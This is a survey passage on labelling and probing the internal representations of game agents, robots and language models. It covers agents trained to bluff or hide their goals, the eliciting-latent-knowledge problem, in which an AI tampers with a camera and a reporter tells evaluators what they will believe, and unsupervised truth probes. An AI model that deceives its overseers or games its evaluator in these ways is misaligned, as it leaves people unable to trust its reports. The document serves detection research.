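An experimenter could also use the hidden and visible versions as a contrast pair for a probe. The difference in activations would at least partly reflect whether the opponent knows what the piece is, which is a fact about the game. To find an intention to mislead, the experimenter would have to compare agents whose bluffs depend on the opponent's knowledge with agents whose bluffs don't.

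### Agents trained to deceive or to hide their goals

Hidden-role games are one setting in which training can produce agents that make no statements. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes games in which players belong to secret teams and most players don't know who is on their side. People usually play these games by talking, but most agents trained for them with deep reinforcement learning couldn't communicate.

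Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built one in which agents only move and shoot. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier collects wood. Blue soldiers can't see anyone else's team. In some training runs, the red soldier received a bonus for actions that would mislead the others about its role:

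bonus = −ln ρ, where ρ = π_true(a) / Σ P(z) π_z(a)

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a in the same situation, P(z) is the observer's current probability for role z, and π_true is the policy for the true role. If the action makes the true role look less likely, ρ is below 1 and the bonus is positive. In the bluffing game, where a player's role is their card, betting a weak hand gives ρ = (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5 and a bonus of 0.69. Betting a strong hand gives a bonus of −0.41, and checking a weak hand gives −0.69.

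Agents don't know what other players have seen or believe, so Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate module to estimate both, including what the other players believed about the agent's role. They used this module only during training.

With the bonus, the blue team gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 without it. A blue player who only counted the players on each team would score 0.659, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red soldier left the blue team worse informed than if it had seen nothing. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only four runs of each kind and the 95 per cent confidence interval for 0.617, about 0.54 to 0.70, includes 0.659. The red soldier's average score also rose only from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss.

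Red soldiers didn't learn to deceive without the bonus, but green soldiers learned to deceive even though they never received one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red soldiers' attempts to pass for green made the blue team hostile to green soldiers, who then had to avoid looking green.

This experiment could supply three kinds of label. The experimenter could label whole agents by whether they received the bonus, or label individual steps by the size of the bonus, which Aitchison and colleagues recorded for every player. A third kind of label could come from comparing what the agent did with what it would have done in another role, which is possible because the network outputs a policy for all three roles at once.

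With any of these labels, a probe might detect an agent's role rather than deception. Smith and colleagues describe this risk for the party game Werewolf, where werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a supposed lie detector could succeed just by detecting who is a werewolf. The same could happen in Aitchison's game, because the agent's input includes a light showing its own team. A fair test would therefore use only red soldiers and compare their misleading steps with their ordinary ones.

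Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to reveal or hide their goals by changing the sign of one number, β:

objective = average reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

The mutual information, I, measures how much an action reveals about the goal to someone who knows the state. The agent, called Alice, gains by making her goal obvious if β is positive and by hiding her goal if β is negative. On a 5-by-5 grid with possible goals in the two top corners, Alice went left or right at once when β was positive. When β was negative, she went up as far as she could before turning, which took no extra steps.

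In a second game, Alice could open either of two doors with a master key, which was further away than the doors' individual keys. She never fetched the master key when she had no reason to hide her goal. When β was negative, she learned to fetch it in about half of the training runs, taking a longer route to keep her goal hidden.

A second agent, Bob, had to infer the goal from Alice's movements. On the grid, he took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. Strouse and colleagues gave Bob's network a single number for storing what he inferred about Alice, and he learned to make it positive for one goal and negative for the other. This number is an unusually direct record of an observer's belief, and an experimenter could use it to label how well Alice was hiding her goal at each step.

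Alice herself is less useful for a probe. Her policy on the grid is a table of probabilities, so she has no activations, and an experimenter would have to train a neural network in her place. She also learned to hide her goal before Bob was introduced, and would behave the same way if he already knew it. She therefore fails the counterfactual test, although the objective rewarded her for hiding.

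*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes buyer agents that come much closer to tactical deception. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees this choice, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second purchase. A naive buyer considers only the current choice, while a savvy buyer with the same preferences and rewards also simulates what the seller will infer and charge.

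Suppose the apple is one step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, and the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5. For the first choice alone, the orange gives 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 and the apple gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a naive buyer tends to choose the orange. A savvy buyer takes the apple, which makes the seller underestimate how much the buyer likes oranges and charge less for them. The trick fails against a seller that expects it and ignores the choice of a nearby apple.

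The label "acts because of the seller's beliefs" is correct by construction for these buyers, because Alon and colleagues wrote the calculation. But the buyers are planning programs rather than trained networks, so there is nothing to probe. Someone could train one network to copy the naive buyer and another to copy the savvy one. The savvy buyer's copy might memorise when to take the apple without learning to simulate the seller, and the label would then be wrong for it.

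None of these studies of robots and game agents reports a deception probe, and the deception probes that Smith and colleagues cite were all for language models. Someone may still have trained one on an agent without language.

### Labelling problems that language causes, and those it doesn't

Smith and colleagues argue that even for language models, researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception. They identify three problems.

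It can be hard to tell whether behaviour that looks deceptive is strategic or reflexive. In one example, a model summarises loan applications, and its training rewards it for favouring some nationalities while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might just have learned to write that way about those applicants. Similarly, a program that bluffs might be planning to mislead its opponent, or it might just have learned to act that way in certain situations.

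A model may also be playing a part. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK benchmark scenario in which it is a secret agent covering up a security breach. The reply described the character's posture and expression as well as its words, as a story would. Smith and colleagues also asked models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and larger and newer models found most of the MASK prompts implausible. A model that takes a prompt for fiction may have no intention of deceiving anyone.

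This problem largely disappears without language, since nobody can tell a chess network to pretend. A similar problem remains in games where everyone expects deception. In the one-card game, the observer's probability of 0.75 is correct on average, and both players know that some bets are bluffs. A probe trained on bluffs that the rules allow might not detect a robot that misleads its overseers.

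The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini usually dropped its roles in the MASK scenarios when told to stop role-playing, but it was very hard to make it stop claiming to be Qwen. An experimenter who had asked Gemini about its identity before giving it the prompt would label this claim a lie, though Gemini may have come to believe it.

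Smith and colleagues point out that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third, and that a language model's beliefs and desires are often both uncertain. They are easier to establish for a game agent, because its card is part of its input and the experimenter usually knows that its training rewarded winning. But the goal an agent learns isn't always the one its training rewarded, as with the CoinRun agent, and an edited game may lead a network to misread its situation.

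Smith and colleagues also consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete:

| Workaround | Weakness in language models | Without language |
|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of intent | Role-play and changed beliefs make it unclear what the model knows to be false | There are no statements, and the nearest label is a misleading act such as "weak hand and bet" |
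| Take labels from written reasoning | It misses deception that the model doesn't write down | There is no written reasoning |
| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | The model may learn a reflex, or may not adopt the belief | A deception bonus may also teach a reflex |
| Study behaviour outside artificial tests | There are many other possible explanations | The same applies to the grasping robot |
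| Train on simple cases and hope the probe generalises | Nobody can check this without trusted examples of strategic deception | The same, and probes rarely carry over between separately trained networks |

The most important evidence missing from agents without language is written reasoning. Current language models usually need to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deception, so the text often provides a clear label.

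A search can partly replace it. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves against a simulated opponent and estimates how good the results are. An experimenter could run this search twice, once with the Scout hidden and once with it revealed. If the chase is valuable only when the Scout is hidden, its value depends on what the simulated opponent doesn't know. This would be better evidence than the chase, because it comes from the calculation that selected the move.

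A search also makes it less certain that there is anything for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program doesn't need to represent discovered attacks, because its search may find that each one is the best move available. A Stratego program could likewise bluff without its bluffs having any activations in common.

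Smith and colleagues also suggest testing a detector without labelling individual examples. Two equally good players play a game that rewards deception, and one of them gets the detector's output. If that player wins more than half the games, the detector provides useful information.

In the bluffing game, this test can't distinguish a deception detector from a card detector. Without help, the observer loses 4 chips in 12 typical deals. With a perfect bluff detector, it folds to the six strong bets and calls the two bluffs, so it wins 2 chips if the bettor doesn't adapt. A probe that only detects the card gives the same result, because every bet with a weak card is a bluff. In a more complicated game, the experimenter could give one player the deception probe and the other a probe for the hidden cards or pieces. The deception probe would have to give its player an advantage to show that it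 detects more than what the agent is holding.

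## Labels supplied by people and by language models

Someone watching a robot can often tell that it is clearing the table, even though nobody could write a program that works this out from the joint angles. An observer like this can label recordings of any agent, including one without language. Using a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) as the observer makes it practical to label thousands of recordings. But the label records what the observer concluded, which may differ from what the agent's activations represent.

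### Choosing which states to label

Labelling by hand is slow, so Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, looked for ways to manage with few labels. Their agents play simple video games with a policy in two parts:

π(s) = f(g(s))

The agent's first part, g, predicts named concepts, such as whether a door is open, from the screen. Its second part, f, chooses an action from these predictions alone. LICORICE uses 300 to 5,000 concept labels to train such agents, whereas an earlier method used 1 to 15 million.

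It requests the labels in several rounds, because an improving agent reaches states that a beginner never sees. In each round it keeps a random sample of the states visited, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. It then trains several concept predictors on the labels collected so far and requests new labels where they disagree most. For concepts with a fixed set of values, the measure of disagreement is

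α(s) = 1 − (share of predictors that give the most common answer)

For example, if three of five predictors answer "open" and two answer "closed", α is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, α is 0 and a label would probably add little. In one game, dropping this step cut the agent's reward from 99 to 58 per cent of the maximum. An experimenter could choose a probe's training examples in the same way, but should test the probe on randomly chosen states, because states that cause disagreement are harder than average.

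No person labelled anything in these experiments. Ye and colleagues simulated a perfect annotator by taking the labels from the games' code or memory. They then replaced it with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024:

| Game | Labels | Agent's concept error with exact labels | Agent's concept error with GPT-4o's labels | GPT-4o's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 300 | 5% | 31% | 30% |
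| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 5% | 98% | 82% |

Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the last two columns are similar, so the agent probably learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes in the first two games. If those mistakes had been random, the agent could have averaged some of them out and become more accurate than GPT-4o, but it didn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because 300 labels are too few to average out many random mistakes, and Ye and colleagues measured GPT-4o's error on only 50 states per game.

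### Naming the purpose of a movement

The concepts in these games all describe the state of the game. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write labels that are closer to intentions. Its method, INDI, improves robot policies that follow written instructions. The vision-language model acts as a teacher and receives the instruction, an image of the scene, a rough summary of the commanded motion and a 1.6-second video of the movement. It writes one sentence about what the movement achieves or works towards, for instance that the gripper is now in position to lift the spoon.

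The main training signal is not the sentence but the teacher's own activations. INDI records them halfway through the teacher's layers as it processes the video and the other inputs, and averages them into eight vectors. The robot policy learns to produce eight vectors that point in the same directions:

loss = average of (1 − cos(policy's vector, teacher's vector))

On four simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of the GR00T-N1.7 policy from 64.3 to 84.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from one task, putting an aubergine in a basket, where success rose from 36 to 96 per cent. Success on the other three tasks rose by 7.1 points on average.

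The choice of teacher made a large difference. The last column below shows how much the teacher's vectors varied between clips, measured as their average cosine distance from the mean direction.

| Teacher | Success | Variation between clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 0.0027 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.5% | 0.0098 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 85.5% | 0.0327 |

The policy taught by Qwen3.5-9B did worse than one trained on actions alone. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's lack of embodied grounding (an understanding of physical behaviour). The teacher's vectors were almost the same for every clip, so the policy could nearly satisfy the loss by always producing the same output. Cosmos-Reason2-8B is Qwen3-VL-8B with further training on physical tasks, so the 12-point difference between them is good evidence that such training helps.

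The evidence that a poor teacher does harm is weaker. The 7-point drop has a standard error of more than 4 points, because each success rate comes from 200 episodes. A control with the same extra components but without the teacher's intent vectors scored 57.0 per cent, so the components may explain much of the drop.

Lee and colleagues also edited the policy's vectors while the robot was working. When they replaced the part that distinguishes tasks, the robot succeeded in 84.5 per cent of episodes if the new values came from another run of the same task, and in 45.2 per cent if they came from a different task. When they inserted values from a late stage of the spoon task, the arm skipped the grasp, moved to the towel where the spoon belonged and pressed down with an empty gripper. The vectors clearly guide this policy, but it was trained to have them, so they are little evidence that an ordinary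 robot policy represents its intentions.

The teacher's sentence is a hindsight label based only on successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for wrong intents and can't revise an intent that the robot's behaviour contradicts.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) states a similar restriction, assuming that the person observed is neither deceptive nor pursuing an unattainable goal. Its system takes a video of a person, generates several possible intentions in words and selects the most plausible. It reached up to 80 per cent accuracy, about as good as human observers. An annotator who made the same assumptions about a robot would often be right, but would mislabel the deceptive behaviour that safety researchers most want to detect.

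### Borrowing names from models of images and text

If a network already relates words to images, nobody has to label individual clips. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) connected a world model to InternVideo2, which represents both short videos and phrases as vectors in a shared space. A small network called the connector learns to predict the world model's latents for eight frames from InternVideo2's vector for the same frames. Training the connector requires no text. Afterwards, the experimenter can give it the vector for a phrase such as "running", and it returns the latents that should correspond to running.

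The vector for a phrase differs slightly from the vector for a matching video, so a second network, the aligner, moves the phrase's vector closer to those of videos. Mazzaglia and colleagues trained the aligner to recover video vectors from noisy copies, again without text.

Mazzaglia and colleagues used a world model's latents for a phrase as a target and rewarded an agent for reaching similar ones. On 14 tasks that the training data covered, the agents scored 0.80 on average, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 1. An experimenter could use the same similarity as a label, by marking every moment whose latents are close to those for "running". Mazzaglia and colleagues didn't test this, but they showed that the world model can turn a phrase's latents back into pictures, which lets the experimenter check them. For still poses, the targets were often slightly in motion.

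These labels depend only on appearance. A robot walking to the door may look the same for eight frames as one walking to the window beside it, and the method would then give both the same label.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, took existing names from a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For some language models, a public database already gives these features names such as "dog". Kravets and colleagues trained a linear map that carries the output of a vision network into a language model, with the loss

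loss = error in the language model's text + error in the SAE's reconstruction

The second term pushes the image's activations towards combinations of features that already have names. With this term, the names of the most active features matched the image, on average, more than three times as often as without it.

The vision network affected how often the name appeared in the right part of the image. With DINOv2, the most active position for a concept lay within the right object 92.7 per cent of the time. With CLIP, which learned to match whole images to captions, the figure was 20.1 per cent, so "cat" might appear on a patch of background. Kravets and colleagues also subtracted or added features at chosen positions to remove or replace objects in the model's descriptions. Removal worked 35 per cent better, and replacement 47 per cent better, than with the best method that used only vision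 features.

Using this method on a chess network would require a lot of text. Kravets and colleagues trained their map on about 1.26 million examples of images with text, and a map for a chess network would need positions with commentary. The second loss term also favours concepts that the language model already has. If the chess network used a concept without a name, the map might assign it the nearest existing name.

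### Random and systematic mistakes

Two equally accurate annotators can have very different effects on a probe. Suppose each labels the same 1,000 moments by whether a gripper is holding an object, and each gets 100 wrong. One has a clear view but makes careless mistakes at random. The other is careful but sees only one camera's view, and wrongly answers "holding" when the empty gripper is between the camera and the object, as with OpenAI's grasping robot.

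Now suppose that one probe has learned whether the gripper is holding the object, and another has learned whether it appears to be holding it on camera:

| What the probe learned | True accuracy | Score on the careless annotator's labels | Score on the camera annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Appears to be holding | 90% | 82% | 100% |

If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a probe with true accuracy a scores

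score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second probe's score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Random mistakes lower both scores but leave the better probe ahead. The camera annotator's systematic mistakes reverse the order, so an experimenter who picks the probe with the higher score picks the worse one.

Random mistakes are also easier to detect and correct. Two annotators who each mislabel 10 per cent of the moments, independently of each other, would disagree on 18 per cent of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the experimenter could work out the error rate from that. Two annotators watching the same camera would always agree, which would look like evidence of accuracy even though both were wrong in the same 100 moments.

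The same difference affects training. Most of the careless annotator's labels are right among similar moments, so a probe tends to learn the truth if it has enough examples. The camera annotator's mistakes follow a simple rule that a probe can learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, so they may correct scattered errors in their feedback but learn errors that follow a simple rule.

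### Eliciting latent knowledge

A probe could learn what the observer believes even if every label was correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for a world model that helps an AI guard a diamond in a vault. The model takes camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

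Some action sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look good. To predict that video, the model presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report facts like these.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

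- The direct translator converts what the model represents into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

When people label the cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the report matters most. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, as the second probe in the table does.

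A probe on a world model is a very simple reporter, so it can't reproduce everything a person would infer, but it may not need to. The world model has to compute the predicted video, so its activations contain information about how the scene will look. That information may be easier to read from the activations than whether someone has tampered with the camera.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

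Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two results about this problem. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer its own model of the world makes most probable. Developers can reward answers based only on what an evaluator can observe. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator would consider most likely.

The first result covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If agents can learn to predict these mistakes, every sufficiently capable agent will be an evaluation simulator. "Sufficiently capable" is a strong condition, since the agent must choose the best policy after any change in its environment.

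The second result, the impossibility theorem, applies when the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

This is a case of goal misgeneralisation. The goals "report the truth" and "report what the evaluator will believe" lead to the same answers throughout training, so a method that doesn't distinguish between them could produce an agent with either goal.

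Both results assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This is doubtful for a chess network, whose concepts may not match any human ones. The first result also requires that the agent's answers affect the world only through its reward.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but this result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favor some solutions over others. A linear probe, for instance, can learn only weighted sums of activations. If only one of the truth and the evaluator's view is available in that form, the probe will learn that one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely either case is, so we need experiments to find out.

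In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still detect the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.4 in untruthful ones, for example, the method would reach about 0.85. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75 per cent.

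Linear probes can therefore often find the truth where the theorem offers no guarantee. But Mallen and colleagues created the errors by fine-tuning models that could already answer correctly. A model that learned from the start to predict what people would believe might represent the truth less clearly.

An experimenter could run a similar test on a simulated robot with a camera and a touch sensor. The simulator can compute whether the gripper is holding the object and whether it looks that way on camera. The experimenter would train a probe only on moments when the two labels agree, then test it on moments when they differ, as with the candidate goals in CoinRun.

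Researchers have also proposed training methods that favour honest reporters over reporters that predict what a person will believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy of training a reporter that isn't useful for predicting the person's beliefs. A second model would try to predict the person's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and training would penalise the reporter if the second model succeeded. One difficulty is that people are usually right in simple cases, so an honest reporter's answers also help to predict what they believe.

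Harris and colleagues tried to overcome an evaluator's flaws by describing the evaluator to the model being trained. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, but also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with a description of a stricter evaluator than any in training. It accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn to use the description, so the method was unreliable even in this simple task.

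For a probe on a robot, the equivalent would be an extra input stating how many cameras the annotator could see. The experimenter would set this number higher when using the probe than when training it, and hope that the probe extrapolated correctly. A plain linear probe couldn't do this, because the extra input would only shift every score by the same amount.

### Decoders that describe activations in words

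A probe answers one question, which its maker has to choose in advance. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) were fine-tuned copies of the model under study. The experimenter inserts that model's activations at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt and follows them with a question in ordinary language.

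They tested these oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without revealing it. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had a secret, named the word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35 per cent of the time. Probes could still read the word from inside these oracles, so they had the information but had learned not to output it. For models trained to refuse questions about their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

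This blind spot could be serious for an agent with one fixed goal. A decoder trained only on that agent might learn to leave the goal out, because the goal, like the secret word, would be present in every example. Training on agents with many different goals might help, but the secret-word experiment didn't test that.

Game networks and robot policies without instructions also have no language-model copy to fine-tune. Someone would have to connect their activations to a language model and train that connection on activations paired with descriptions. As a rough guide to the number of pairs needed, Lee and colleagues trained a decoder on about 9,900, each matching their robot policy's intent vectors with the teacher's sentence. Measured against the teacher's sentences, the decoder's had an F1 score of 0.69 for objects and 0.43 for verbs, so it was better at naming objects than actions.

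A model generated these sentences from video, so the decoder would learn any systematic mistakes in them. A decoder for goals would need pairs that share a scene but have different descriptions because the agents differ. Agents with different measured preferences, like Brown and Young's, could supply these pairs, with descriptions such as "this agent prefers diamonds to crosses". A probe could learn the same preferences without the sentences. A decoder would be worth the extra work only if it also answered questions that nobody had made labels for, and the experimenter would then need another way to check the answers.

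## Unsupervised probes found by logical consistency

An experimenter can check whether a set of answers contradicts itself without knowing which answers are right. "The cup is on the table" and "the cup isn't on the table" can't both be true, so any representation of truth in a network should have opposite values for the two statements. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses this requirement to train a probe without labels.

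### How CCS works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave a language model yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" They gave it each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations as h⁺ and h⁻ respectively. One version is true, but the experimenter doesn't need to know which.

The versions also differ in their last word, and a probe could tell them apart by that alone. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions, μ⁺, from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No":

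h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺, h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

They then trained a linear probe, p = σ(w · h̃ + b), to minimise

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

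The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because reversing all of a probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the labels.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but its CCS probe remained as accurate as before. This was an early sign that a probe might recover what a model represents even when its output is wrong.

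### One game of Pong seen by both players

In a blog post, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues adapted CCS to agents that play Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A Pong state has no negation, so they instead used the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. If a state is worth 0.6 to one player, it should be worth −0.6 to the other.

They had two agents play each other and recorded every moment from both players' points of view, s and s′. The probe's output f should lie between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win), and the loss is

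loss = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The second term, with weight α, pushes both outputs towards 1 or −1, so that the probe can't just output zero.

The main agent studied has a critic network and a separate policy network. In late layers of the critic, the probe found a direction that behaved like value, which isn't surprising because the critic outputs an estimate of value. In the critic's earlier layers and in the policy network, the probe tended to find which side the ball was on or approaching. Probes trained with the critic's outputs as labels did find value in the policy network.

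Dumas and colleagues judged these results from visualisations and did not measure how well the probes matched the critic's estimates or the actual rewards. Pong was also a poor test for this agent because its critic rated most positions as about even until the ball had passed a paddle. The supervised probe may therefore have detected only that the ball had gone past.

The loss itself explains much of the failure. Suppose the player has a slight advantage and α is 1:

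| What the probe reads | f(s) | f(s′) | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is on my side | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| True value | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The ball's side has a lower loss than the true value for every positive α, which fits the finding that changing the weight made little difference. At α = 0, all three are equally good. A probe can reduce the penalty on value by scaling value up until it is close to 1 or −1. But if most positions are nearly even, the probe has to magnify small differences and the noise in them, whereas the ball's side is clear in almost every frame.

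Dumas and colleagues also tried to normalise the activations as Burns and colleagues had, but never thoroughly tested their code. Even correct code would probably not have helped, because the ball is on the left player's side about half the time. The feature "ball is on my side" therefore averages about zero over all the left player's views, and subtracting the average leaves it unchanged. To remove it, the experimenter would have to normalise separately for states with the ball on the left and on the right. The simulator can supply the ball's position, but the experimenter has to know in advance that the feature needs removing. Dumas and colleagues expect this to be much harder in more complex games.

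### The most prominent feature wins

CCS has the same weakness in language models. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question about an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Its two outputs for each question add up to 1 and are completely confident, so its loss is zero.

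The theorem doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it. In Pong, the equivalent is easy to construct. For any feature g,

f(s) = [g(s) − g(s′)] / 2

has opposite values for the two players. If g is the height of the player's own paddle, f is half the difference between the two paddles' heights, which has little to do with who is winning. A network that represents both heights would let a linear probe read it.

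Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt.

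CCS also made similar predictions to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most and does not use logical consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a likely reason. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the confidence term were 81 to 100 per cent accurate, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for probes trained with only the consistency term. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in these datasets the direction representing truth was one of these.

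### Two repairs

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that "Banana" doesn't cancel out, even though it appears in both versions of a question, because networks also represent combinations such as "exactly one of 'positive' and 'Banana' is present". This combination changes between the two versions. To remove it, they average the activations of each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages and normalise each cluster separately. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", the combination disappears. In the random-word test, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels.

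Laurito and Hänni, two of the researchers on the Pong project, worked on this method, but it wouldn't remove the ball's side from Pong. "Ball is on my side" is 1 for one player and −1 for the other, so it always averages to zero over the pair and the clusters can't depend on it. The method avoids removing truth for the same reason.

Schouten and Bloem changed the objective instead. They look for directions along which the two halves of a pair nearly cancel, relative to how much each half varies:

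ratio = Σ[w · (h̃⁺ + h̃⁻)]² / Σ[(w · h̃⁺)² + (w · h̃⁻)²]

A feature scores 0 if its values in the two halves are always opposite, and 2 if they are identical. In Pong, values of 0.2 and −0.2 would score 0, the same as 1 and −1. This removes the unfair penalty on small values, but value and the ball's side still score the same.

The calculation also produces a ranked list of directions instead of one, which can show that several features fit. On a dataset about causes and effects, a closely related version of the method found two prominent directions. The first tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70 per cent accuracy. Schouten and Bloem interpreted the first direction by reading the examples with the most extreme values along it. Someone could inspect Pong frames in the same way.

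### Elicitation without labels in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods use a language model's own predictions as a source of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels y₁, y₂, … that maximises

score = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. The score is high if the labels follow a pattern the model can detect. Counting contradictions rules out trivial patterns, such as labelling every example true.

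On tests of truthfulness and arithmetic, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant from Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. But when the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in it favored that rule over the model's usual criteria for a good poem.

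Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods closed most of the gap to correct labels on several of the same datasets. One method puts the model's earlier answers back into its prompt as examples. They also had trouble reproducing the original method. In one attempt, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46, and an experimenter without labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

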